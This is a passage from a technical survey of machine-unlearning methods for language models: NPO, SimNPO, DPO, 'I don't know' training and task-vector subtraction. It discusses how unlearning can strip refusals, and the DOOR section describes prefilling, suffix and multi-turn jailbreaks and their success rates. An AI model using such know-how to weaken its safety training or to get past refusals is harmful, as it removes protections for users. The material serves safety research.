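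### Forgetting half of TOFU and more

NPO's reputation comes from Zhang and colleagues' 2024 experiments on TOFU. When the model had to forget ten of the 200 authors, only the NPO-based methods reached the 0.05 threshold for meaningful forgetting. With twenty authors, only NPO with a retain term reached it while keeping most of the model's utility. Forget quality under NPO rose and then leveled off, whereas under gradient ascent it peaked and then fell sharply.

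Zhang and colleagues then enlarged the forget set. At 20% and 30% of the authors, NPO with a retain term was again the only method to pass 0.05. At 50%, the standard version reached only about 0.001, still well ahead of its competitors. They had to raise the weight of the retain term to 5 to pass 0.05 at 50%, and they raised it to 12 for 90%. Model utility stayed above 0.55 in both cases, a result no earlier method had come close to.

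The retain term contributed substantially to these results. In the runs with twenty authors, raising its weight from 0 to 2 improved forget quality as well as utility, which surprised the researchers. They suspect that the term preserves sentence patterns while NPO removes the facts, so the model fills familiar patterns with wrong names, much as a model that was never trained on the authors would. Raising the weight from 2 to 5 lowered forget quality again. The success on large forget sets therefore came from combining NPO with a tuned retain term, and it gives little reason to expect that NPO's own brake would have been enough.

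### SimNPO and the reference model

NPO measures progress against the reference model. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is a poor measure and calls the problem reference model bias. Suppose the reference model gave one single-token answer a probability of 0.9 and another 0.02, and a model never trained on either would give each 0.01. When both probabilities have dropped to a tenth of their starting values, NPO with β = 1 gives both answers the same weight of 0.18. But the first, at 0.09, is still nine times as likely as it would be without training, while the second, at 0.002, is already only a fifth as likely. NPO therefore keeps pushing down examples that need no further unlearning, and pushes too weakly on the ones that the model had memorized best.

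Fan and colleagues tested this on ten TOFU authors by separating strongly memorized examples from weakly memorized ones. On the strongly memorized examples, NPO ended further from the retrained model than their own method did. They similarly argue that long answers are easier to forget because the reference model tends to be worse at them. They also object that every example's weight starts at 1, so the brake is off during the first steps of training, when the model still has all its capabilities.

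Their method, SimNPO, drops the reference model and divides the log-probability by the answer's length $|y|$:

$$L_f(\theta) = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right)\right]$$

If $s = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$ is the typical (geometric mean) probability of a token in the answer, the gradient is gradient ascent's multiplied by

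$$\frac{1}{|y|}\cdot\frac{2s^\beta}{1+s^\beta}$$

With β = 1, SimNPO gives the two one-token answers starting weights of 0.95 and 0.04, whereas NPO gives both a weight of 1. Once their probabilities fall to 0.09 and 0.002, SimNPO weights the first about forty times more heavily than the second. Answer length also no longer drives the ratio to extremes, because $s$ is an average over tokens.

Removing the reference model creates two problems. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller et al., 2025) points out that although SimNPO's loss has a lower bound, nothing in it limits how far the model drifts from the original, and reports that utility drops sharply even with a retain term. SimNPO also judges an answer by its absolute probability, so it lowers the probability of both answers the model memorized and answers that are likely because any competent writer of English would phrase them that way.

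### How NPO fares in recent comparisons

Evidence that NPO does not reliably prevent collapse appeared in the same year as its promising TOFU results. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, report that plain NPO quickly diverged in their pilot runs on hazardous knowledge, so they added a retain term. Later comparisons on similar material suggest that a retain term is not always enough.

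In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) compared twelve unlearning methods on WMDP with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The forget set was plain text about biosecurity, and the retain set came from Wikipedia. They tuned the learning rate and the weight of the retain term, and for NPO they also tried β values from 0.01 to 0.1. NPO lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions to 28%, close to the 25% of random guessing. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which pushes the model's internal states on forget-set text towards a random vector, lowered it to 27%. But the model scored only 46% on MMLU after NPO, against 60% after RMU.

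The gap was wider when the models had to write. Asked an open question about the risks of obtaining virus particles, the NPO model repeated one meaningless string. RMU's reply was also useless, but RMU preserved much more of the model's ability on the study's tests of mathematics and instruction following. Fan and colleagues found that NPO had lowered the logits of all four options in a multiple-choice question to similar values, far below those of the tokens in the malformed output. A wrong choice is therefore weak evidence about whether the model has lost a particular piece of knowledge.

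*Unlearners Can Lie*, from May 2026, found an even steeper loss. The table compares the original model with the two unlearned versions on MMLU accuracy, the number of correct answers to a set of world-knowledge questions, and the rate of following instructions.

| | Original | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 58.5% | 43.7% | 49.5% |
| Correct world-knowledge answers | 1,591 | 53 | 1,332 |
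| Instruction following | 99% | 0% | 95.4% |

The model collapses after NPO, even though the method was meant to prevent this. It can hardly answer an open question and follows no instructions, although it still gets nearly 44% of the multiple-choice questions right.

The same paper shows how such a model can appear honest. When the researchers added an "I don't know" option to the hazardous questions, models trained with some methods in the gradient ascent family, in which the paper includes NPO, chose it remarkably often. The rate dropped towards chance when the researchers shuffled the option's position, because the models had been choosing a position on the list.

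SimNPO does better than NPO in both comparisons, and the benchmark for the 2027 conference ranks it first among methods that work by lowering the probability of forget-set text. RMU ranks first overall. These results call for some caution because the SimNPO paper and both comparisons share an author, Sijia Liu of Michigan State University. NPO's figures are clearly poor, but a group that has developed a successor to a baseline may tune the baseline less carefully than its inventors did.

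The broadest tuning effort comes from outside that group. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) ran about 2,400 settings across eight benchmarks and compared each method's whole range of trade-offs between forgetting and utility instead of a single model. A score of 1 means that a method reaches the target level of forgetting with no loss of utility. The paper's new method, PINT, reduces the statistical dependence between the model's internal states and the tokens to forget. It averaged 0.95, while none of the six baselines, which included NPO and SimNPO, averaged more than 0.90. PINT's lead does not make the older methods look hopeless when they are tuned carefully.

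Shkabrii and colleagues also noticed that NPO could raise utility on TOFU above that of the original model. The retain term trains the model on answers that reappear in the utility test, so part of the score comes from extra training on those answers. They counted any utility score above the original model's as 100%. The same effect may have contributed to earlier TOFU results for NPO with a retain term.

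Fan and colleagues found that retraining on some of the forgotten text brought back less knowledge with NPO than with RMU, and that jailbreaks were less effective. They attribute the jailbreak result to the NPO model's poor writing, which makes it hard for the model to reveal anything. After fine-tuning on unrelated tasks, however, the NPO model recovered more of the hazardous knowledge than the RMU model, as measured by the multiple-choice test. On MUSE's Harry Potter books, compressing the NPO model's weights to 4 bits each raised its score on forgotten facts from 2.1 to 30.3. The same compression changed nothing on WMDP.

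It is not settled why NPO does so well on TOFU and so badly on WMDP. TOFU consists of short answers about invented people who appear nowhere else, while the biosecurity text in WMDP shares most of its words with ordinary science writing, so suppressing it is likely to damage much more of what the model needs. The low values of β also matter. At β = 0.01, an answer is still pushed down with 99% of the initial strength after its probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value. A developer who picks that value to suit long passages is therefore using something close to gradient ascent on short ones.

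### A stable update can still remove refusals

Even a well-tuned NPO run, with fluent output and steady benchmark scores, may damage safety training. The weight is always positive, so for a single forget example NPO's update points in the same direction as gradient ascent's. If $R$ in the G-effect is the prediction loss on refusals of dangerous requests, the weight changes the size of the G-effect but not its sign. An example that would erode refusals under gradient ascent therefore also erodes them under NPO, but more slowly. Over a whole forget set, the mix of weights can change the update's direction, but nothing in the loss steers it away from damaging refusals.

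The comparisons above would probably not reveal such damage, because none of their utility tests measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. Shkabrii and colleagues describe their own method's effect on safety behaviour as an open question.

The risk is clearest when the forget set contains refusals. As a simplified example, suppose a model gives one fixed refusal to a dangerous request with probability 0.95, and we apply NPO to that refusal with β = 1. The weight drops to 0.18 only when the probability has fallen to 0.095. By then the model nearly always gives some other reply, and because the brake has preserved its ability to write, that reply may well be competent help with the request.

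## Training on a replacement answer: DPO and "I don't know"

Gradient ascent and NPO make the unwanted answer less likely but don't specify what the model should write instead. Other methods train the model to give a replacement answer, usually a sentence such as "I don't know". The output then tends to stay readable, but the model may learn to give the replacement to questions it should still answer. The wording also matters, because some replacements resemble the refusals taught by safety training.

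### Two ways to teach the new answer

The simpler method is ordinary training on new answers. In the version that Maini and colleagues introduced with TOFU, the developer keeps the questions in the forget set, pairs each with a random template from a list $D_{\text{IDK}}$ of 100 sentences like "I don't know", and lowers the prediction loss:

$$L_f(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f,\; y'\sim D_{\text{IDK}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)\big]$$

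The forgotten answer appears nowhere in this loss. It loses probability only because the template gains some.

DPO uses both answers. The template is the preferred answer $y_w$, and the forgotten answer is the rejected one $y_l$. If $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the ratios of their current probabilities to those under the reference model, the DPO loss becomes

$$L_f(\theta) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{r_l}{r_w}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

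and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L_f = \mathbb{E}\Big[w\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big)\Big], \qquad w = \frac{r_l^\beta}{r_w^\beta + r_l^\beta}$$

Training moves against the gradient, so the $y_l$ term lowers the probability of the forgotten answer, as gradient ascent does, and the $y_w$ term raises the probability of the template, as ordinary training does. Both terms have the same weight $w$, which starts at 1/2 and shrinks as the template becomes more likely relative to the forgotten answer.

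We can see the difference in the three-city example by adding a fourth token, "I", which begins the sentence "I don't know" and has a starting logit of −2. The table gives the probabilities after eight steps with a learning rate of 1.

| | Lima | Cairo | Oslo | "I" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 65.7% | 24.2% | 8.9% | 1.2% |
| Ordinary training on "I" | 5.5% | 4.9% | 3.5% | 86.1% |
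| DPO, β = 0.1 | 3.2% | 34.3% | 12.6% | 49.9% |
| DPO, β = 1 | 29.8% | 44.7% | 16.4% | 9.1% |

DPO raises the logit of "I" and lowers Lima's by the same amount, leaving the other two unchanged. With β = 1, the weight drops so fast that the most likely answer after eight steps is Cairo, which is neither the forgotten answer nor the replacement. Ordinary training raises the probability of "I" much more, but Lima is still the most likely of the three cities, so a user who gets the model past its opening word may still obtain the fact.

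### Three replacements for one forgotten answer

Suppose the forget example asks where a private individual was born, and the answer to forget is Lima. As the replacement answer, a developer using DPO could choose an abstention ("I don't know where she was born"), a refusal ("I can't share personal information about her") or unrelated neutral text ("Bread dough rises slowly in a cold kitchen"). The form of the DPO update suggests that each would have different side effects.

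Training on "I don't know" makes the model more likely to claim ignorance when asked a biographical question. Harmless questions of the same kind are the most likely to be affected, so the model may say it doesn't know where other people were born. Dangerous requests look quite different, so the model should still refuse most of them. If the training also affects these requests, the model might say it doesn't know how to make a poison. That reply is harmless, but it doesn't show whether the model would still refuse if it believed it knew.

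When the replacement answer is a refusal, the model learns to use the language of its safety training on a harmless question. It should then refuse both dangerous and harmless requests at least as often as before. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports a similar effect for unlearning that targets the model's internal states instead of its answers. Adding a "refusal" direction to those states during unlearning made models refuse harmless instructions, and removing it stopped them refusing harmful ones. A random direction had little effect on refusals.

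Neutral text contains no words of refusal, so it should add the fewest false refusals. But if its effect spreads to dangerous requests, it makes refusals less likely there, because a refusal is a safety-trained model's most likely reply, and it teaches no sensible reply in its place. I expect this choice to carry the greatest risk of making the model too compliant, though the closest experiment, the "mismatch" term of Yao and colleagues, used random answers with gradient ascent rather than DPO.

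The choice of replacement answer matters more when the forgotten answer is itself harmful, because the forget prompt is then a dangerous request. Training the model to prefer a refusal amounts to more safety training, whereas training it to prefer neutral text directly teaches it to answer dangerous requests with something other than a refusal.

In practice, developers mix the types. The templates in *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) mostly cite copyright or privacy, but one tells the user that the model's guidelines don't allow an answer, which would also fit a request for a weapon. *LUNAR* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) makes the choice explicit. Its method moves the model's internal states on the questions to be forgotten towards its states on a reference group, which can be either harmful prompts or questions about invented things that the model admits it cannot answer. It then picks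 the layer to edit by checking that the replies resemble a lack of information and don't cite danger or ethics.

### How ignorance spreads

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) measured the spread most clearly, in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*. They made a Llama 2 chat model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the invented authors in TOFU. Besides the usual word overlap and answer probabilities, they measured whether replies varied their words, kept their meaning and agreed with the facts. Their utility score is the harmonic mean of these measures over the remaining invented authors, real authors and world facts. Forget efficacy is 1 minus the average of the same measures, except word variety, on the forget set.

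| | Utility, 2 authors | Utility, 10 authors | Utility, 20 authors | Forget efficacy, 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, prediction-loss retain term | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| DPO, KL penalty | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.84 |
| "I don't know", prediction-loss retain term | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| "I don't know", answer preservation | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| NPO, prediction-loss retain term | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.77 |

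The collapse was severe, though the harmonic mean exaggerates it because it falls to zero when any one of its components does. After DPO on 10 authors, word overlap with the correct answers was under 1% for both retained authors and real authors, and 27% for world facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. After "I don't know" training, overlap on world facts was zero. These models still wrote fluently, so this is over-forgetting caused by false abstentions. Both methods did more damage than NPO on these tests.

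Yuan and colleagues attribute the spread of "I don't know" answers to the similarity between questions about forgotten and retained authors. Training makes the template more likely after questions about forgotten authors, and questions about retained authors look almost the same. The usual retain terms protect the probability of the correct answers, but that probability had fallen little. After "I don't know" training on 20 authors, tokens in the correct answers to retained questions still had an average probability of 0.83, although the model hardly ever gave those answers.

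The first token probably accounts for much of this gap. If the first token of a 20-token answer has a probability of 0.01 and each of the others has a probability of 0.87, the average is 0.83, but the model will almost always start with a different token. The same applies to the forget set, where the average was 0.74. The model had learned to open with a template but kept most of what it needed to complete the forgotten answer.

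### The answer-preservation loss

Yuan and colleagues' remedy is a retain term that deals with the templates directly. For a retained question $x$ with correct answer $y$ and a random template $y'$, the answer-preservation loss is

$$L_{\text{AP}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This is DPO with the roles reversed and no reference model. The correct answer is now the preferred one, and "I don't know" is rejected. The gradient raises $y$ and lowers $y'$, both with the weight

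$$W = \frac{1}{1 + \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)\big)^{\beta}}$$

The weight, and with it the protection, increases as the template becomes more likely relative to the correct answer. With β = 0.1, the value they used, the weight is 0.20 when the correct answer is a million times more likely than the template, 0.50 when the two are equally likely, and 0.80 when the template is a million times more likely.

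The table shows how well answer preservation worked on TOFU, and combining its loss with DPO also kept utility high. It was less effective on real people. Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to forget 20 people it could answer questions about accurately, used 20 others for the retain term and tested on a further 20. Utility on the test group was 0.61 before unlearning, zero after DPO or plain "I don't know" training, and 0.53 with answer preservation. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, fell from 51% to 34% even with answer preservation, and to under 9% with DPO. Multiple-choice accuracy on MMLU barely changed under any of these methods.

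The loss also needs enough retained questions. When the researchers removed 20 authors at a time until 90% were gone, the model kept answering questions about the remaining authors but lost general knowledge. Adding unrelated instructions to the retain set largely prevented that loss of knowledge. Forgetting may also be weaker than originally reported. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) measured a forget efficacy of only 0.61 for the method on 20 authors, and raised it above 0.80 by adding a separate forgetting method.

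The answer-preservation loss could also weaken safety training. It makes abstentions less likely on harmless questions, and if the abstention templates are worded like refusals, it could make the model somewhat less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Yuan and colleagues' tests contain no dangerous requests.

### Marking where ignorance should stop

A more specific replacement answer can also limit the damage to knowledge the model should keep. *Learning to Refuse* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested a model that had to forget a tenth of 466 real people. With a KL penalty, generic "I don't know" training removed 96% of the model's accuracy on the forgotten people but kept only 52% of its accuracy on the others. Refusals that name the person, such as "I'm afraid I can't help with inquiries about" followed by the name, removed 94% and kept 64%. Adding questions in which the researchers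 had swapped one person's name for another's raised the share kept to 68%.

In that study, DPO removed only 22% of the accuracy on forgotten people and kept 87% on the rest, whereas Yuan and colleagues found that it destroyed utility on the same base model. The two teams used different questions and scores, and neither result explains the other. Evidently, DPO can forget too little, and its effects can also spread too far beyond the target.

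More recent work attributes much of the problem to the training data. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses retain sets that include close neighbours of the forgotten topic, questions with the same sentence pattern, and questions that share only a word with it. For example, a model that forgets the Challenger disaster should still be able to identify the first repeated letter in "Challenger". The paper's method, JensUn++, bases its replacement answer on what the model already says about things that don't exist, and gives the first token half the weight in the loss.

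After Llama-3.2-3B had forgotten four topics in turn, the share of facts that at least one standard question could still elicit fell from 95% to 3%. None of the replies to forget questions were gibberish, compared with 25% under NPO. Accuracy on retained questions fell from 53.2% to 51.6%, with a larger drop, from 44.0% to 38.7%, on the questions closest to the forgotten topics, so some damage still spreads to closely related questions. Singh and colleagues found the same unevenness in the earlier version of the method, which uses "No idea" as its target. Refusals and broken refusal text made up 0.5% of replies about space missions but 9.0% of replies about topics close to the Cod Wars, a series of fishing disputes.

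### Replacement answers on hazardous knowledge

Fan, Wang and colleagues' comparison of twelve methods on WMDP, which found the poor writing after NPO, had better results for replacement methods. These methods generally did better on forgetting and utility combined than the gradient ascent family, but worse than methods like RMU that disturb internal states. DPO was the best of the three replacement methods tested, and the model's scores for instruction following and school mathematics after DPO stayed close to the original model's.

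On multiple-choice questions, replacement methods seem to cause much less forgetting than the others. This is expected, because learning to say "I don't know" does little to stop a model from choosing the right letter. When the models had to write their own answers, DPO caused the most forgetting of the three.

This is compatible with the TOFU results because the tests differ in how closely the retained material resembles the forgotten material. Mathematics has little in common with biosecurity, while one invented author's biography is much like another's. Yuan and colleagues' data show both effects in one model. After DPO reduced its utility on questions about other people to zero, the model still solved 72% of the same kind of mathematics problems, compared with 76% before.

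It is harder to explain why "I don't know" training with answer preservation kept much less utility than DPO on WMDP. Fan, Wang and colleagues attribute this to its forget loss, which keeps raising the probability of the template when DPO would already have eased off. If they are right, ordinary training instills the replacement answer better than DPO for the same reason that it is more likely to overtrain it.

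### Why DPO is a weak teacher of refusals

When the replacement is a refusal of a dangerous request, the developer wants the model to learn it thoroughly. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* that DPO's gradient makes it badly suited to this. The weight $w$ depends only on how much the refusal's probability has risen relative to the harmful answer's. With β = 0.5, if the harmful answer drops to a ten-thousandth of its original probability and the refusal's probability doesn't change, $w$ falls from 0.5 to about 0.01. Training then nearly stops before the model has learned the refusal. The loss also doesn't penalize other replies, so the freed probability may go to a different harmful answer.

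DPO can even make the refusal less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to refuse unsafe prompts, and its refusal rate on those prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals, because the model that generated them already refused most of the time.

In the four-token example, each logit moves independently, so the preferred token always becomes more likely. In a real model, a logit depends on how well the model's internal state aligns with that token's vector. DPO pushes the state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two vectors are nearly alike, their difference may point towards a different token's vector. Training small models to prefer "No" over "Never" could sharply raise the probability of "Yes".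 Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers prevented the loss of refusals. Adding ordinary training on the preferred answers also prevented the loss, but raised refusals less than filtering did.

This failure is less likely in privacy unlearning, because "I don't know" and "Lima" are very different answers. It becomes a danger when a developer collects "harmful" answers from a model that often refuses, without checking which ones are refusals.

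Zhao, Cai and colleagues' alternative, DOOR, teaches the refusal and removes the harmful answer with separate terms:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y_s \mid x, y_{h,<k}) - \frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_h \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $y_s$ is the refusal, $y_h$ is the harmful answer, and $y_{h,<k}$ is the opening of the harmful answer, cut off at a random point. The first term is ordinary training and teaches the model to refuse even after it has begun to comply. The second term is NPO. The refusal term now has a constant weight of 1, regardless of how likely the harmful answer is, so its gradient shrinks only as the refusal becomes likely.

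The comparison used Llama-3-8B, and every method included the same cut-off harmful openings and some ordinary training on harmless examples. A variant called W-DOOR gives extra weight to the tokens that matter most in a refusal, such as "cannot". In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of a harmful answer for the model to continue. A suffix attack adds an optimized string to the prompt.

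| | Original | DPO | Refusal training only | DOOR | W-DOOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful prefilling attacks | 54.7% | 21.0% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 3.4% |
| Successful suffix attacks | 30.7% | 13.3% | 14.3% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| Successful multi-turn attacks | 52.1% | 52.1% | 51.1% | 48.9% | 44.7% |
| Refusals on XSTest | 40.9% | 45.6% | 39.6% | 40.7% | 44.0% |

Most of the gain against prefilling attacks comes from refusal training alone. Adding NPO helps more against suffix attacks than against prefilling. Neither helps much against multi-turn attacks, and on the smaller Gemma-2-2B, DPO resisted these better than DOOR.

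DPO made the model more reluctant with harmless users without teaching it to refuse harmful requests reliably. It raised refusals on XSTest by almost five points and left the model easier to attack than DOOR did. W-DOOR also refused more often on XSTest. Zhao, Cai and colleagues suspect this is because the openings used in training are cut off at random points. Some end before anything harmful has appeared, so the model learns to switch to a refusal after harmless text.

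## Subtracting a task vector

In task-vector subtraction, the developer first trains a copy of the model to give the unwanted answers more often, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original model. The method takes little compute and often suppresses those answers, but it does nothing to protect the model's other abilities, including its ability to refuse harmful requests.

### One training run and one number

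The developer fine-tunes the copy on the forget set with ordinary training, usually for several passes, until it overfits and reproduces the examples closely. If $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ stands for the copy's weights, the task vector and the unlearned model are

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{ref}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{ref}} - \alpha\,\tau$$

where the scale α is a positive number that the developer chooses after training.

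In the three-city example, we can treat the logits for Lima, Cairo and Oslo (2, 1 and 0) as the model's weights. Four steps of ordinary training on "Lima" with a learning rate of 1 change them by 0.87, −0.61 and −0.26. That change is the task vector, and the table shows what happens when we subtract multiples of it.

| Scale α | Lima | Cairo | Oslo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
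| 1 | 33.0% | 53.3% | 13.8% |
| 2 | 10.7% | 75.6% | 13.7% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 86.2% | 11.0% |

Ordinary training slows down as the probability of Lima approaches 100%, so the task vector stays fairly short. This is a problem if the model has already memorized the fact. If Lima had started with a logit of 6 and a probability of 99%, the same four steps would have raised its logit by only 0.04, and α would have to be about 80 to make Cairo as likely as Lima.

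With the other update rules, the developer can watch the loss on the forget set and the retain set during training. Subtraction happens in one step, so the developer can't monitor it this way. The loss during fine-tuning measures how well the copy has learned the material, not how well subtraction will remove it. To measure removal, the developer has to build the edited model at several scales and test each one. This requires no further training, but the outcome depends on what the developer tests.

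*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method. In its image model experiments, the vector was subtracted at the largest scale that preserved at least 95% of the model's accuracy on a control task. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, used subtraction to repair image classifiers trained on corrupted data. To remove a planted backdoor, they chose the smallest scale at which the backdoor worked no more than 1% of the time. Only the first rule limits damage to other abilities, and only the second requires a set amount of forgetting. Neither would prevent a chatbot from losing its refusals unless the developer included refusals in the tests.

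### The original experiments

Ilharco and colleagues tested subtraction on image models with eight target tasks, such as recognizing cars, traffic signs and handwritten digits. The control task was ImageNet, a standard test of recognizing everyday objects. In the largest model, average accuracy on the target tasks fell by 45.8 percentage points. The researchers also made GPT-2 Large, an early language model, less toxic by fine-tuning a copy on toxic internet comments and subtracting the resulting change in weights from the original model.

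| | Accuracy on target tasks | ImageNet accuracy | Toxic outputs | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.8% | 75.5% | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Task vector subtracted | 19.0% | 72.9% | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector | 60.9% | 72.9% | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9% | 16.3% | 0.0% | over $10^{10}$ |

The random vector had the same length as the task vector in each layer, so the forgetting came from the direction of the change, not just its size. The small loss on the control tasks is less informative, because the researchers chose the scale to limit that loss. For GPT-2, they used the largest scale that raised perplexity by no more than half a point.

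The comparison with gradient ascent also favours subtraction, because only the subtraction models had the size of their update adjusted after training. When Ilharco and colleagues moved the ascent models part of the way back towards the original, those models achieved an even better trade-off between forgetting and control accuracy than subtraction did. Much of subtraction's advantage in the table may therefore come from choosing the size of the update afterwards.

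They also found that subtraction worked best on tasks where fine-tuning had greatly improved the model. They called this a limitation because the method is weakest on behaviour the model already shows strongly. The memorized version of the Lima example has the same problem. But fine-tuning on harmful answers should greatly change a chatbot that refuses dangerous requests, so its task vector should be long. A large part of that vector may encode how to stop refusing.

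### When subtraction spares another skill

The angle between two task vectors gives a first indication of whether subtracting one will affect the other. A common measure is the cosine of the angle, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 for opposite ones. Ilharco and colleagues found that the vectors for different image tasks were mostly close to orthogonal, except for related tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits and recognizing house numbers.

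Suppose that safety training moved a model's weights by a vector $s$, and that fine-tuning on the forget set moves them by $f$. Both have length 1 and lie in a plane, with $s = (1, 0)$. If the cosine between them is $c$, then $f = (c, \sqrt{1-c^2})$, and subtracting it leaves

$$s - \alpha f = \big(1 - \alpha c,\; -\alpha\sqrt{1-c^2}\big)$$

The first coordinate is what remains of the safety vector. The second is movement at right angles to it.

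| Cosine | Safety vector removed, α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 | Sideways movement, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 15% | 30% | 45% | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 40% | 80% | 120% | 0.60 |

At 120%, the edit removes the whole safety vector and also pushes the model in the opposite direction. The amount removed depends as much on the forget vector's length as on its angle to the safety vector. A forget vector three times as long as the safety vector removes 90% of it even when the cosine between them is only 0.3.

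The cosine can also be negative. Training on harmful answers works against safety training, so it should produce a vector that points partly away from $s$. At a cosine of −0.3 and α = 1, subtraction makes the safety component 30% longer. In this simple picture, the model then refuses more often, and some of the extra refusals may be of harmless requests.

*When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves conditions under which subtraction works in a one-layer transformer. Each task is a yes-or-no classification that depends on one pattern in the input, and the theory compares these patterns rather than the task vectors. If the patterns are unrelated, subtracting one task's vector keeps the error on the other task low, as long as the scale is not too large. Subtraction also works when the patterns conflict, so that getting better at one task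 means getting worse at the other.

When the patterns are aligned, the theorem gives no guarantee for subtraction. It allows only zero or small positive coefficients for the target's vector, and only if the alignment is limited. The setting is also easier than real unlearning because the starting model hasn't learned either task. The researchers add the vector of the task to keep and then ask what coefficient the target's vector can have, so leaving out the target's vector can count as successful unlearning.

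The researchers illustrated the three cases with image models that classified digits as odd or even. The digits were red or green, and they controlled how colour related to the answer in each task. With unrelated tasks, subtracting at the best scale left 95% accuracy on the task to keep and 50%, or chance, on the target task. With conflicting tasks, the figures were 94% and 5%. With aligned tasks, subtracting nothing worked best, and accuracy on the target stayed at 91%.

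A second result from 2025 refers to the task vectors directly. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vector Bases*, consider two tasks that a model learns separately from the same starting weights $\theta_0$. The weights that suit task $j$ are $\theta_0 + \tau_j$, while subtracting task $i$ at full scale puts the model at $\theta_0 - \tau_i$. The squared distance between these points is

$$\|\tau_i + \tau_j\|^2 = \|\tau_i\|^2 + \|\tau_j\|^2 + 2\,\tau_i\cdot\tau_j$$

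If both vectors have squared length $C$, this is $2C$ when they are orthogonal and $3.6C$ at a cosine of 0.8. From this kind of expansion, Zeng and colleagues prove that the loss on task $j$ rises by at most

$$K\,C\left(\tfrac{3}{2} + \varepsilon\right)$$

where $K$ limits how sharply the loss can bend near the fine-tuned weights and ε measures the similarity of the task vectors. Even for orthogonal vectors, the limit is $1.5KC$ and not zero. Full alignment raises it to about $2.5KC$, but doubling the length of the vectors quadruples it. As a guarantee, then, a short task vector is worth more than an orthogonal one.

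### Ethos and SKU

A task vector usually contains more than the behaviour the developer wants to remove. A copy of the model trained on toxic comments also learns how internet comments are written, and subtracting everything it learned makes the original model worse at ordinary text. *Ethos* (Gao, Niu and colleagues, 2024) tries to separate the unwanted behaviour from the rest.

They first fine-tune the model on harmless text of the same kind, such as non-toxic comments, which gives an auxiliary vector $\tau_{\text{aux}}$. They add this vector to the model and split each weight matrix $W$ of the result into independent directions using singular value decomposition, $W = U\Sigma V^\top$. Then they express the change $\Delta W$ from training on toxic comments in those directions:

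$$S = U^\top\,\Delta W\,V$$

Gao and colleagues assume that small entries of $S$ reflect general knowledge, which the model had already and barely needed to change, and that large entries reflect the toxic behaviour. They set every entry below 3% of the largest to zero, turn the rest back into a filtered vector $\tilde\tau$, and compute

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{ref}} + \tau_{\text{aux}} - \alpha\,\tilde\tau$$

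Their tests on OPT-1.3B make it possible to judge the two changes separately. All rows except the first use a scale of 0.6.

| | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.5% | 12.5 |
| Plain subtraction | 1.0% | 16.6 |
| Auxiliary vector, no filter | 1.0% | 12.7 |
| Filter, no auxiliary vector | 1.5% | 16.6 |
| Ethos (both) | 0.0% | 12.6 |

Nearly all the improvement in perplexity comes from the auxiliary vector. This is probably because both vectors contain the style of internet comments, so adding one offsets what subtracting the other removes. The filter alone gives almost no benefit. In a separate test on memorized text, where Gao and colleagues used no auxiliary vector, Ethos performed about as well as plain subtraction.

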